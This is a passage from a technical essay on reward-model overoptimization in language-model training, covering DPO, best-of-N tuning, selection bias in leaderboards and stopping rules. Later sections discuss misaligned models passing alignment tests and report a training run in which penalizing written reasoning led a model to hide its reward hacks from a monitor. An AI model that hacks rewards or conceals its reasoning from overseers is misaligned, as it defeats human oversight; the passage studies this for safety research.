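DPO puts this expression into the loss that would otherwise train a reward model. The developer can then fit the policy directly to the preference pairs, raising the probability of each chosen answer relative to the rejected one. β still controls how far the policy can move from the reference.

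In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same expression, and tried seven values of β for each. GPT-4 served as the gold reward by comparing each model's summaries with those in the dataset. All three methods showed the familiar hump, with the win rate rising and then falling as the KL budget loosened. The runs with the loosest budgets peaked after a quarter of the training data and then declined. The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest model showed little or no decline when trained with IPO.

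The reinforcement-learning law fitted these win rates well, with a typical error half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-N law, fitted about as well. The data therefore support using the square root of the KL divergence as the measure of distance, but they don't distinguish between the two formulas, which put the peak in different places.

A method without a proxy can still overoptimize, because preference data cover a tiny part of all possible answers and training can move probability to answers that nobody has compared. Rafailov and colleagues illustrate this with a prompt that has three possible answers. Suppose the data contain one vote for the first answer over the second, one vote for the second over the first, and nothing about the third. The loss is lowest when the policy treats the first two alike. A policy that splits its probability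 evenly between them does this, but so does a policy that always gives the third answer.

In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) regard the decline in DPO as overfitting to the preference data. They reserve the term "reward overoptimization" for cases where a policy explores and finds answers that its reward model overrates. The distinction matters for the remedy, since a better reward model does nothing for DPO. It matters less for choosing β or a stopping point, because the developer sees the same curve either way.

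Policy size seems to matter in Rafailov's experiments but not in Gao's, but the two findings are compatible. Gao and colleagues varied the policy's size and kept the proxy fixed. In DPO the policy also serves as the reward model, so a smaller policy is also a worse proxy.

Dai and colleagues also checked the pattern without a gold reward model. They trained a policy with PPO against a reward model built from real preference data and had GPT-4o compare its checkpoints with the starting model. The policy beat the starting model 50.8 percent of the time after 79 steps but only 46.8 percent after 158, while the proxy reward kept rising. The win rate fell by only four points, though they call the decline severe, and two checkpoints don't show the shape of the curve between them.

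Gao and colleagues used the laws to predict what happens if developers pause k times, at equal intervals, to collect fresh labels and retrain the reward model. They assumed that a and b stay the same and that distances add up. The formula then becomes d·(a − b·ln d + b·ln k), so the peak moves k times as far out and becomes k times as high. They expected the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that retraining slows overoptimization, but that each further round helps less.

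### HedgeTune

Gao's laws describe the peak after the fact. HedgeTune, the algorithm by Khalaf and colleagues, computes it from a sample of answers that carry both a proxy score and a true score. It replaces each proxy score with its percentile u among the reference policy's answers, and writes r(u) for the average true reward at that percentile. Since best-of-N picks percentile u with density N·u^(N−1), the average true reward is

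f(N) = ∫₀¹ r(u) · N·u^(N−1) du

At the peak the slope of f is zero, which gives the condition that HedgeTune solves:

∫₀¹ r(u) · (1 + N·ln u) · u^(N−1) du = 0

For a trial value of N, the algorithm multiplies each true score by the weight (1 + N·ln u)·u^(N−1) and adds up the results. The weight is positive for answers near the top and negative for those below, with the sign changing at about the 88th percentile when N = 8. A positive sum means the top answers are still better than those they displace, so N should grow. The algorithm uses a standard root-finding method such as bisection to find the N at which the sum is zero, then rounds it to a whole number.

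This works only if there is a single peak to find. By Gui and colleagues' limit on the number of turns, there is at most one if r(u) itself turns at most once. Integrating the slope by parts shows why:

f′(N) = ∫₀¹ r′(u) · |ln u| · u^N du

If true reward rises up to some percentile c and falls beyond it, the slope of f is the sum of the gains below c and the losses above c, with the change at each percentile u weighted by |ln u|·u^N. Raising N by one multiplies each weight by u, so the weights above c shrink less than those below it, and the losses grow relative to the gains. Once the losses outweigh the gains, they do so for every larger N, so f changes direction at most once.

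Take a true reward of r(u) = u − ½u²⁰ as an example. It rises with the proxy up to the 89th percentile and then falls, and the answers with the very highest scores are worth 0.5, no more than a middling answer. Under best-of-N the average of u^k is N/(N + k), so

f(N) = N/(N + 1) − N/(2(N + 20))

| N | Average proxy percentile | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.476 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.717 |
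| 8 | 0.889 | 0.746 |
| 14 | 0.933 | 0.727 |
| 32 | 0.970 | 0.662 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.573 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.509 |

The slope is zero where (N + 20)/(N + 1) = √10, or N = 7.8, so HedgeTune would return 8. Choosing 14 instead would lose about 0.02, or 7 percent of the gain over a single sample, and choosing 100 would lose 64 percent. As with Gao's laws, the loss is small for a twofold error near the peak but large for a tenfold one.

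Khalaf and colleagues state their theorem for any bounded, non-negative true reward, which is too general. Adding a small group of excellent answers at the very top gives r(u) = u − ½u²⁰ + ½u⁴⁰⁰. This reward stays between 0 and 1, as the theorem requires, but the average true reward now peaks at 0.756 for N = 8, falls to 0.671 near N = 78, and climbs to 0.866 by N = 1,000. The slope is zero at both the peak and the dip, so a root-finder could return either. The proof applies a result about fixed functions to a function that changes with N. HedgeTune therefore also needs the condition on r(u), which a developer can check only with true scores from the whole range, including the extreme top.

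In one set of experiments, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post and built a proxy that agreed with the true reward except among the top answers, where it reversed the order. They used HedgeTune to find where the true reward peaked and to tune soft best-of-N, which picks one of the N answers at random, with a temperature that sets how strongly it favours higher scores. Even when the proxy misranked only the top 5 percent of answers, the tuned version earned about 10 percent more true reward than plain best-of-N from roughly N = 50 onwards.

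In a more realistic experiment, Khalaf and colleagues reused data from *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). The data contain 12,600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, all scored by a gold model trained on human preferences. They trained proxies with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 gold-labeled pairs, flipping a quarter of the labels in some runs. When the gold reward rose and then fell as N increased, they found the N at which it peaked, and soft best-of-N could hold the reward at that level for larger N. When a proxy disagreed with the gold model throughout, the best setting was the reference policy itself.

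The experiment used about ten million gold scores across 800 prompts. Khalaf and colleagues say the calibration has to be done only once, but no developer could afford that many human ratings.

### Stopping at a reward value

The methods so far limit the distance from the reference policy or the number of samples. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) instead limit the proxy reward. They study systems that add up the scores of several reward models, each for a different aspect of quality. Each score is a useful guide only up to some value, so they train the policy to reach that value but not exceed it.

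They find these values by experiment. A developer trains policies without restraint, tracks a separate evaluation score, and notes how much proxy reward the policy was earning when that score peaked. The values depend on one another, and Moskovitz and colleagues found that correlation between the reward models significantly affects them. If two models both favour long answers, for example, raising one score raises the other, and a value found for one model alone may be wrong when both are in use. Moskovitz and colleagues also offer a version that searches for the values during a single training run. This saves computation, but the search still has to compare policies by some score other than the proxy.

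Once the target is known, training keeps the policy as close to the reference as it can while holding the reward at the target. A weight μ sets how strongly each update favors reward over closeness to the reference. It rises when the reward is below the target and falls when the reward is above it. With one reward model, the policy that reaches a given average reward at the lowest KL divergence has the same exponential form as the solution of the KL-penalized objective, so the target is in principle another way to specify β, in units of reward.

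Dai and colleagues tried this method as a baseline for their own. They used a gold model with 8 billion parameters, proxy models with 0.8 to 2.7 billion, and a single reward model in place of several rule-based rewards in the original work. To find the stopping point, they trained policies without a KL penalty, plotted proxy reward against gold score, and marked where the gold score began to fall. They repeated this several times and kept the most conservative value.

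The method held the proxy reward near the target, but the gold score kept changing. Policies with the same average proxy reward can differ greatly in the quality of their answers, so a policy can drift from one to another without changing that average. Answer lengths also varied unpredictably during training. Dai and colleagues conclude that the proxy reward alone may not be enough to tell when overoptimization begins. They were promoting their own method and had adapted this one to a different setting, so the result doesn't show that the original version fails in the same way. But using reward as a stopping signal has this problem however the method is implemented.

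They also compared several KL coefficients. With the KL penalty, the gold score rose consistently only close to the reference policy. With their own method, which penalizes tokens that are improbable under the reward model's training data, the gold score kept rising at larger divergences. This agrees with Gao's advice not to compare methods by their KL divergence, and it means that the divergence at which the gold score peaks for one training method may be wrong for another.

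### Finding the same settings without the gold reward

A developer could try to use Gao's laws with a small number of human ratings by measuring quality at two low values of N, solving for a and b, and computing the peak. Suppose that the best-of-N law holds exactly with a = 1 and b = 0.2, which puts the true peak at 6.25 nats, or N of about 1,400. Suppose also that the developer measures quality perfectly at N = 4 but is off by 0.05 at N = 16, a typical error for an average of 400 ratings when individual scores have a standard deviation of 1. The estimated peak is then at N = 130 if the measurement is too low and at about 760,000 if it is too high.

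The choice of N still turns out better than the estimate it is based on. The developer would keep 96 percent of the peak gain with N = 130 and about 83 percent with N = 760,000, which takes nearly six thousand times as much computation. When the estimates are this uncertain, it makes sense to use the lowest plausible one. All of this assumes that the law holds for the developer's own reward model, which only gold scores beyond the measured range could confirm.

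The finding about the KL penalty may mean a developer does not have to tune both β and the stopping point, but it does not give a value for either. Gao and colleagues needed gold scores to show that the penalty and early stopping were equivalent, and a developer with a different optimizer would need them too.

Rafailov's experiments used GPT-4's comparisons to identify the best β and the best checkpoint. The training statistics would not have been enough, because among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the policy's accuracy at ranking preference pairs was clearly related to the win rate. Adding a length penalty changed the curve but did not remove the decline. A developer could use GPT-4 for the same comparisons, but would then be choosing the setting that is best by GPT-4's judgment.

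Dai's version of constrained training took its stopping point directly from the gold model. Keeping the most conservative of several runs protects against differences between runs, but every run needed gold scores.

HedgeTune needs the least data and computation, because it uses only true scores on a sample of the reference policy's answers and doesn't require training a policy. The number of scores it needs depends on the N at which the true reward peaks. At N = 8, about 90 percent of the answers that best-of-N returns come from the top quarter of the proxy's ranking, so a sample of 200 rated answers includes about 50 from that quarter. At N = 100, 95 percent come from the top 3 percent, which accounts for only about 6 of the 200. A developer can rate more answers from the top of the ranking, but has to decide in advance how far up to look.

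For developers who can't obtain true scores, Khalaf and colleagues suggest calibrating against a judge model or a stronger reward model that is too expensive for routine use. They add that a developer with only preference data can still find a good setting by ordinary hyperparameter search. Each option replaces the gold reward with another evaluation signal, so the chosen N is where that signal peaks.

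## What is given away when an evaluation picks the setting

When a developer uses a benchmark, a judge model or a panel of raters to choose β, information from that evaluation enters the finished system. This is called leakage, a term that covers three different problems. The score reported for the chosen setting may be too high. A method described as needing no true labels may in fact depend on them. Or the evaluation may favour a model that exploits the evaluator's errors. Fresh ratings of the chosen model correct an inflated score but don't fix the other two problems.

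### Why the winning score is too high

Suppose that ten values of β produce equally good models, each with a true win rate of 50 percent against the reference policy, and that raters make 400 comparisons for each model. A single comparison, scored 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the average of 400 has a standard error of 0.5/√400, or 2.5 percentage points. Chance differences in prompts and raters will raise some models' measured win rates, and the developer will pick the model with the highest one.

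We can work out the size of this luck from the density that describes best-of-N. The highest of K independent draws falls at percentile u with density K·u^(K−1). With z(u) for the value of a standard normal variable at percentile u,

expected excess of the winner = standard error × ∫₀¹ z(u) · K·u^(K−1) du

The integral is 0.56 for two settings, 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for fifty. With ten settings, the winner therefore looks about 3.8 points (1.54 × 2.5) better than it is, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

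The choice itself did no harm here, because all ten models were equally good. When the settings really differ, part of the winner's lead is real. If the true win rates are normally distributed with standard deviation s, and the standard error is e, luck accounts for a share e²/(s² + e²) of the lead. If s and e are both 2.5 points, the winner of ten appears to be 5.4 points above the average setting but is really 2.7 above it. If s is 5 points and e is still 2.5, the apparent lead is 8.6 points and the real lead is 6.9. Tuning on noisy ratings can therefore improve a system while overstating its quality.

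The simplest remedy is to collect 400 new comparisons for the winner alone and report only those. This adds a tenth to the cost of the ratings and removes the bias. Testing every setting on the same prompts also helps, because a hard prompt then lowers all the scores together. If the settings share half of their error variance, the inflation falls from 3.8 points to 2.7. A developer who can't collect new ratings can widen the margin of error to account for the selection, for instance with a conformal correction.

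### Private testing on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by public vote. A visitor enters a prompt, compares answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. A statistical model then turns the votes into a score for each system. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that the operators let a few companies test several private versions of a model and publish only one. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google.

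They measured the effect of luck by submitting two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, so the gap is unremarkable. That implies a standard error of nearly 11 points, so two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average. If Meta's 27 versions had been equally good and had similar margins, the best would have beaten their average by about 21 points through luck alone.

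Singh and colleagues also submitted two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had done well in Cohere's internal tests. The versions scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Some of this gap may reflect a real difference in what voters liked, but the margins of error still overlap slightly.

The simulations in *The Leaderboard Illusion* are harder to use because the paper's figures disagree. In a summary, testing 10 versions raises the best score by about 100 points, but in the description of the simulation, testing 20 versions raises it by about 50. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, objects to the larger figure and says that the numbers in the original plot have nothing to do with Chatbot Arena. It also disputes the paper's count of open models. According to The Decoder, LMArena denies that submitting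 several versions automatically gives a company an advantage.

The operators add that they publish a score only for the model a company releases, a policy they say they designed to stop companies from reporting their highest test score. The software developer and blogger Willison objected that a company can still test dozens of versions and release the one that scored best. If the operators score the released model only on votes cast after its release, luck in the earlier votes doesn't inflate its score. If they keep the earlier votes, some inflation remains until later votes far outnumber them. In both cases the company still gains from having found the version that voters like most, and part of that gain may be real quality.

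Many of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Their interest in the outcome doesn't affect the arithmetic of the winner's curse, which depends only on noisy scores and the freedom to choose among them.

### How repeated choices add up

A choice among K settings reveals at most log₂K bits about the evaluation, because there are only K possible choices. For example, choosing among ten values of β reveals at most about 3.3 bits. This limits how misleading the chosen model's score can be.

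For any one model, the chance that the average of n comparisons exceeds the true win rate by more than ε is at most exp(−2nε²). If the final model could have been any of M models, the chance that at least one of them is so overrated is at most M times as large. Setting that chance to 5 percent gives

ε = √( ln(20M) / 2n )

| How the developer chose | Possible final models (M) | Bits | Limit with 400 comparisons | Limit with 10,000 |
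|---|---|---|---|---|
| One setting, fixed in advance | 1 | 0 | 6.1 points | 1.2 points |
| Best of 10 | 10 | 3.3 | 8.1 | 1.6 |
| Best of 200, all fixed in advance | 200 | 7.6 | 10.2 | 2.0 |
| 20 rounds of 10, each building on the last winner | 10²⁰ | 66 | 24.8 | 5.0 |

Both of the longer searches test 200 models, but in the search by rounds, each winner determines which settings are tested next. Chance errors in the ratings could therefore have led the developer to any of 10²⁰ final models. The limit grows with the square root of the total number of bits from all rounds.

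These limits describe the worst case, but a careless search can do real damage. Suppose a benchmark has 400 yes-or-no questions and a participant submits 100 sets of random answers. The participant reverses every set that scores below half, then answers each question by majority vote over all 100 sets. The vote will score about 65 percent on the benchmark but 50 percent on new questions, because the participant has learned only about this answer key and not about the subject.

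*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) addresses this problem for machine-learning competitions, in which participants submit repeatedly and adjust to their scores. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) notes that hyperparameter tuning is the same task and that even adaptive early stopping is a case of it. A developer who watches a benchmark during training and stops at the best checkpoint is like a competitor who makes many submissions.

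The Ladder limits what each submission reveals. It publishes a new score only when a submission beats the participant's previous best by a large enough margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. With 200 submissions to a 400-question test, showing the participant every exact score can reveal up to about 1,730 bits. If the leaderboard shows only the best score so far, in steps of 5 points from 50 to 100, its whole history carries at most 55 bits. By the formula above, the final model's score could still be 23 points too high on 400 questions, but only 4.5 on 10,000. The method therefore suits large automatic benchmarks better than small sets of human ratings.

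Blum and Hardt proved an error guarantee for the Ladder that holds even when each submission depends on all earlier results, and they tested the method on real submissions to a competition on the website Kaggle. Under the guarantee, halving the error takes about eight times as much data. A randomized version in *Climbing a shaky ladder* needs less than six times as much, compared with four times for a model fixed in advance. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attack that causes severe overfitting on small samples, because the Ladder still reveals the best score. It proposes publishing an estimate from a random resample of the data instead of the score itself.

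With the reusable holdout, the developer tunes on one dataset and keeps another hidden behind a program that answers questions about it. When a model scores nearly the same on both datasets, the program returns the score from the tuning data, so the developer learns very little about the hidden set. When the scores differ by more than a threshold, the program returns the hidden score plus random noise. After a fixed number of these noisy answers, the developer needs new data.

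Both methods guard only against chance errors in a finite sample. A judge model that overrates long answers will also overrate them on the hidden data.

### Labels that a method claims not to need

A method can also have an undisclosed dependence on the true objective. Suppose a paper proposes a penalty that needs no labels, and its authors choose the size of the penalty by comparing gold rewards. Each run then needs no labels, but a developer without labels can't choose the size the same way.

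An evaluation can give away valuable information even when it reveals only a few bits. In the earlier HedgeTune example, the true reward peaks at N = 8. Among the seven values of N in that example, a developer who trusts the proxy would choose 1,000, which raises the true reward by 0.033 over a single sample. A developer who can see the true reward would choose 8 and gain 0.270. The choice carries at most 2.8 bits, yet it makes the gain about eight times as large. A limit on bits restricts how much chance can inflate a score, but it doesn't restrict how much the information is worth.

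Fresh ratings don't solve this problem either. They may confirm that the tuned method scores 0.27 higher than the baseline, but tuning it still required the true reward. The fair claim is that the method performs well when a developer has enough labels to tune it, which is the kind of claim Khalaf and colleagues make for HedgeTune.

Comparisons between methods become unfair when one gets more tuning than the other. If researchers try 25 settings of a new method and one setting of the baseline, with 400 comparisons per setting, luck alone gives the new method an advantage of about 4.9 points. New ratings remove that advantage, but the new method still benefits from a wider search for a setting that works. To compare the methods themselves, researchers should give each the same number of trials and the same access to labels. They should also report results for a default setting, or for one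 chosen without labels, because a developer who has no labels would get those results. Researchers in offline reinforcement learning face the same problem when they tune on online returns.

Using a default setting can also hide the dependence on human ratings. Mukobi and colleagues began their sweep of β from a published recipe that used 0.2. Someone who adopts such a value from a recipe tuned on human ratings doesn't need to collect new ratings, but still relies on the earlier ones and assumes that the old setting suits the new reward model.

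### When the evaluator is wrong in a consistent way

An evaluator's systematic errors can decide which model wins, even if its scores contain no chance error. Suppose that ten models differ in true quality with a standard deviation of 2 points, and that the evaluator's systematic errors vary between models by the same amount. If quality and error are unrelated and normally distributed, the winner scores about 4.4 points above average but is really only about 2.2 points above it. The arithmetic is the same as for the winner's curse with chance error, but here rating more answers with the same evaluator doesn't help, because systematic errors don't average out.

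The selected model is still better than the average one. The result is worse when the judge's errors grow as the developer loosens the restraint. This happens, for example, when loosening it makes answers longer and the judge gives longer answers higher scores. The developer then has a sequence of models ordered by how strongly they exploit the judge.

Does choosing by a flawed test do as much damage as training on it? AI alignment researchers debated this in 2025, taking as their example a test for misalignment, that is, for whether a model pursues something other than what its developers want. Suppose that developers have a list of training ideas, of which 10 percent produce aligned models. Their test passes 90 percent of aligned models and 10 percent of misaligned ones. Now suppose they train a model with a random idea from the list, test it, discard it if it fails, and repeat until one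 passes. Of all candidates, 9 percent are aligned and pass, and another 9 percent are misaligned and pass, so

P(aligned | pass) = 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09) = 50 percent

The probability of passing is 18 percent, so the developers need 1/0.18, or about 5.6, attempts on average.

The developers could instead add a penalty for failing the test to the training objective. The example assumes that for every misaligned model that fails the test, there is another misaligned model with nearly the same weights that passes. Training then needs only a small change to satisfy the test, so the developers probably end up with a model that passes but still has the original 10 percent chance of being aligned. Similarly, an employer who asks passers-by to translate a sentence into French will mostly find French speakers, but if the employer posts the sentence a day ahead and offers a reward, people who don't speak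 French can look it up.

### Objections to the resampling argument

The 50 percent depends heavily on the starting numbers. If only 1 percent of ideas work and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a passing model has about a 2 percent chance of being aligned. Several tests can help if their errors are independent. In that case, passing three tests as good as the one in the original example would raise a model's chance of being aligned from 1 percent to 88 percent. But tests designed by the same team may well miss the same misaligned models.

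Training ideas are also unlikely to succeed or fail independently. Suppose there is an even chance that alignment is hard and none of the ideas work, and otherwise 20 percent of them do. The average is still 10 percent, but resampling until a model passes now gives a 35 percent chance of alignment, rather than the 50 percent it would give under independence, because in the hard case the developers continue until a misaligned model passes. Each failure also makes the hard case more likely. If ten models fail before one passes, the chance of alignment falls to 19 percent, whereas under independence the number of failures would not change it.

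Developers seldom choose their next attempt at random. They use earlier scores to decide what to try, and they usually want the highest score rather than any score above a threshold. If this directed search raises the share of misaligned models that pass from 10 to 50 percent, a passing model has only a 17 percent chance of being aligned. If the share rises to 90 percent, the test no longer distinguishes aligned from misaligned models. According to the original argument, real validation does lie somewhere between random resampling and training, but much nearer to resampling.

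A published response rejects the general rule that developers should always keep a good test out of training. It starts from Bayes' rule in the form of odds:

odds of alignment after a pass = odds before the test × P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned)

Training on the test can lower the ratio on the right, but it can also raise the odds before the test. If it reduced the ratio from the example's 9 to 1, it would match resampling by raising the share of aligned models from 10 to 50 percent, and do better above that. The response suggests that this could happen if training on the test early, while a model is too weak to evade it, instils lasting values. The original example rules this out by assuming that training leaves the share of aligned models unchanged.

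A developer who can afford only three full training runs has a 45 percent chance of seeing any model pass. The response therefore recommends using failed runs to identify and discard bad ideas, rather than drawing again from the same list. This is sensible, but it is also a directed search, so the test's later results deserve less trust.

Correlation between runs is probably the most serious objection to choosing the strength of conservatism by evaluation. Selection can help only where the runs differ, and ten runs that differ only in β share their data, reward model and starting point. If one has learned to deceive the evaluator, the others may have too.

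### How much selection can amplify a flaw

The guarantee for best-of-N also applies to choosing among training runs. If a single run has probability p of producing a flawed model that fools the evaluator, the probability of choosing such a model from K runs is at most K·p. With ten runs and p = 1 percent, that probability is at most 10 percent.

The same rule applies to resampling until a model passes, with the average number of attempts in place of K. In the example, 9 percent of candidates are misaligned models that pass, and multiplying this by the average of 5.6 attempts gives the 50 percent chance of ending up with a misaligned model.

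As with best-of-N, the guarantee helps little if the flaw is common. It is also weaker when developers use earlier scores to plan later runs, because p may rise from one run to the next. The limit is then the sum of the runs' separate probabilities, which the developer cannot easily know.

Direct training has no comparable limit and can extract much more from an evaluation. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned models on a fixed amount of data and raised the share that came from Chatbot Arena from zero to 70 percent. The win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark of similar prompts, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. Some of that gain may be real skill at the kind of request that Arena users make, but the benefits on other tasks were limited.

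### A penalty on written reasoning

A Gemini training run shows how direct pressure can affect a warning signal. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers can check these steps for signs of reward hacking, which means earning reward by a shortcut instead of doing the task. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this written reasoning.

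*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning. Features of the solutions that Google associates with hacking became 26 percent more common, and the share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. A developer who looked only at the drop in hacking terms would have concluded that the penalty worked.

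The penalty changed what the model wrote much more than it changed the model's behavior. If the 26 percent is also the growth in the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks rose from 11 to 46, while hacks that the model mentioned fell only from 89 to 80.

In a comparable run where the penalty had no access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the decline. The evidence comes from a small run that was not part of any production model, and the count of hacks relies on indirect signs in the solutions. The figures are strong evidence that training can spoil a monitor, but they do not measure how much safer selection is, because Google did not test using the same signal only to choose among finished runs. Dragan and Popa cite the incident as an example of why Google does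 not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

Anthropic has made a similar mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that the company accidentally trained against the written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), of Claude Mythos Preview in about 8 percent of training episodes, and that this was at least its second such incident. So before a signal is used as a held-out check, someone has to verify that the training program did not score it, even if the developer intended to keep it out of training.

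### When tuning on the evaluation is acceptable

Tuning does not harm the conclusions when a developer compares a few settings fixed in advance, on a large sample, with an evaluator whose errors don't grow as the restraint loosens. Choosing the best of ten settings, with 10,000 comparisons each, inflates the winner's score by at most about 0.8 points on average. With smaller samples the choice may still be good, but the developer should not report the score used to make it.

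Developers should disclose the tuning whenever readers will compare the result with other methods or take it as evidence that a method works without labels. A useful disclosure includes the evaluator, the number of settings, the number of ratings per setting, and whether earlier scores influenced later trials. Mukobi and colleagues provide most of this by listing ten values of β with their scores. The DAPO team, by contrast, used accuracy on AIME 2024 both to compare design changes and as its main result, so readers can't separate the improvement from the effect of selection.

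An evaluation stops being a check on a particular failure when the developer has trained against it, or has searched so persistently that models could pass by exploiting its errors. The damage is greatest if no held-out check covers that failure, as with safety in Tülu 3. Choosing among a few runs does less damage. If one run in a thousand would produce a flawed model that passes the test, choosing among ten runs keeps the risk of selecting such a model at or below 1 percent. That limit no longer applies once training has used the test's output, and the developer then needs another check whose errors are different.

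## Theoretical rules that put an assumption in place of the truth

A developer can avoid tuning on an evaluation by assuming how wrong the proxy is and calculating the setting from that assumption. Several papers derive rules for doing this. Each rule replaces the true objective with an assumed number, such as an angle, a failure rate, an average error or a correlation, and gives a guarantee that holds if the number is right. The developer still needs a source for the number, and a mistake in it can have serious consequences.

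### The angle between proxy and truth

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) treats rewards as directions in space. In an environment with finitely many states and actions, we can describe a policy by its occupancy measure, a list with one number for each pair of a state and an action. Each number records how often the policy takes that action in that state, with later steps counting for less. A reward function is a list of the same length, and multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the policy's total reward. If we treat each policy's list as a point in space, a policy earns more reward the further its point lies in the direction given by the reward function.

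The points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. The angle θ between the proxy and the true reward, measured within the dimensions of that solid, is zero exactly when the two rank all policies in the same order. Optimization first moves the policy straight along the proxy's direction, and the true reward rises too if θ is below 90 degrees. When the policy reaches a face of the solid, it can only move along that face. Its direction then turns away from the proxy's, possibly far enough that the true reward falls.

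Suppose that the direction of travel makes an angle φ with the proxy. The true reward lies within θ of the proxy, so it is at most φ + θ away from the direction of travel. It cannot fall while φ + θ is at most 90 degrees, which is the same as cos φ ≥ sin θ. A developer can measure cos φ without knowing the true reward, because it is the proxy gain per unit of distance divided by the length of the proxy vector, ‖R‖. This gives the stopping rule:

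stop when (proxy gain of the next step) / (distance moved in that step) < sin θ · ‖R‖

Training stops when the proxy's rate of increase falls to 17 percent of its fastest possible rate if θ is 10 degrees, 50 percent if θ is 30 degrees, and 87 percent if θ is 60 degrees. (The paper's pseudocode reverses the inequality, which would end training at the first step.) If the proxy's rate of increase only declines during training, this stopping point also gives the best worst-case true reward of any point on the path.

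Karwowski and colleagues tested the stopping rule on grid worlds and on random and tree-shaped environments, the largest of which had a few hundred states. They built proxies by mixing the true reward with a random one in varying proportions. In 19.3 percent of 30,400 experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as optimization increased. With the stopping rule, it never fell. The 19.3 percent figure depends on this mixture of environments and proxies, so it is not an estimate of how often real reward models produce such a fall.

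The rule also lost a lot of true reward, between 10 and 44 percent on average, depending on the size and type of environment. For example, when θ = 30 degrees and the direction of travel is 70 degrees from the proxy, the rule stops training because the true reward could be as much as 100 degrees from the direction of travel, and each further unit of distance would then lose 0.17. But the true reward could also be only 40 degrees away, and each unit would then gain 0.77. The rule gives up the possible gain to exclude the possible loss. In the four-fifths of experiments without a fall in true reward, stopping early could only lose reward or leave it unchanged.

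In these simulations, the true reward and the angle θ were both known. Karwowski and colleagues suggest that a developer could estimate θ from the reward-learning method and the amount of training data, or measure it directly with an expensive source of true reward such as expert judgement. But the angle gives equal weight to every state and action, including those that the data never cover. Underestimating θ makes the worst case as bad as with no stopping rule, while overestimating it only stops training earlier than necessary. For a language model, the occupancy measure has an entry for every possible text, so a developer would have to estimate distances from samples, which may be noisy and require a lot of computation.

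### A failure rate for the reference policy

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a rule that needs no description of the proxy's errors. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, gives the example of an agent that is told to make money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash. Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, ranks the reference policy's actions by the proxy and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

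An action in that top share becomes 1/q times as likely as it was under the reference policy, and every other action becomes impossible. No kind of failure can therefore become more than 1/q times as frequent. Best-of-N has the same cap when N = 1/q, so the same calculation sets N. If the reference policy fails with probability p, and the developer will tolerate a failure rate of t, then

N · p ≤ t, so N ≤ t/p

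If the reference policy gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries and the developer will accept one in 500, N can be at most 20. In the worst case, the proxy scores dangerous answers above all others, and the chance of a dangerous answer at N = 20 is exactly 1 − 0.9999²⁰, or about 0.19981 percent, just within the tolerance of 0.2 percent.

This calculation gives the largest N that is safe against one kind of failure. Quality may peak at a smaller N, which the calculation does not identify. If the reference policy already fails more often than the developer can accept, no N is small enough.

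The failure rate is easier to obtain than most facts about the true objective, because a developer can measure it on the reference policy before any optimization. But confirming that failures are rare takes many ratings. If none of n rated answers is a failure, we can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, so supporting a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 answers without a failure. With only 3,000 such answers, the upper limit on the rate is about 1 in 1,000, and N may be no more than 2. The rate also has to hold for the prompts that users send. If those prompts raise the failure rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, best-of-20 could fail in 2 percent of cases.

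*when to use quantilization*, a post on the LessWrong forum, states the assumption behind the stronger guarantee about total value. Anything the explicit reward omits must be harmful and must be rare in the demonstrations that the system imitates. The post argues that teachers may forget to list some failures but should remember the ones they often commit themselves. The assumption does not hold for flaws such as human raters' preference for long answers.

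### The reward model's average error

A failure rate treats each answer as either acceptable or not, but most reward-model errors are a matter of degree. Huang and colleagues instead describe the reward model by its mean squared error ε², averaged over the reference policy's answers to a prompt. They combine this with a measure of how far a policy concentrates on particular answers:

C(π) = E[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ], with y drawn from π

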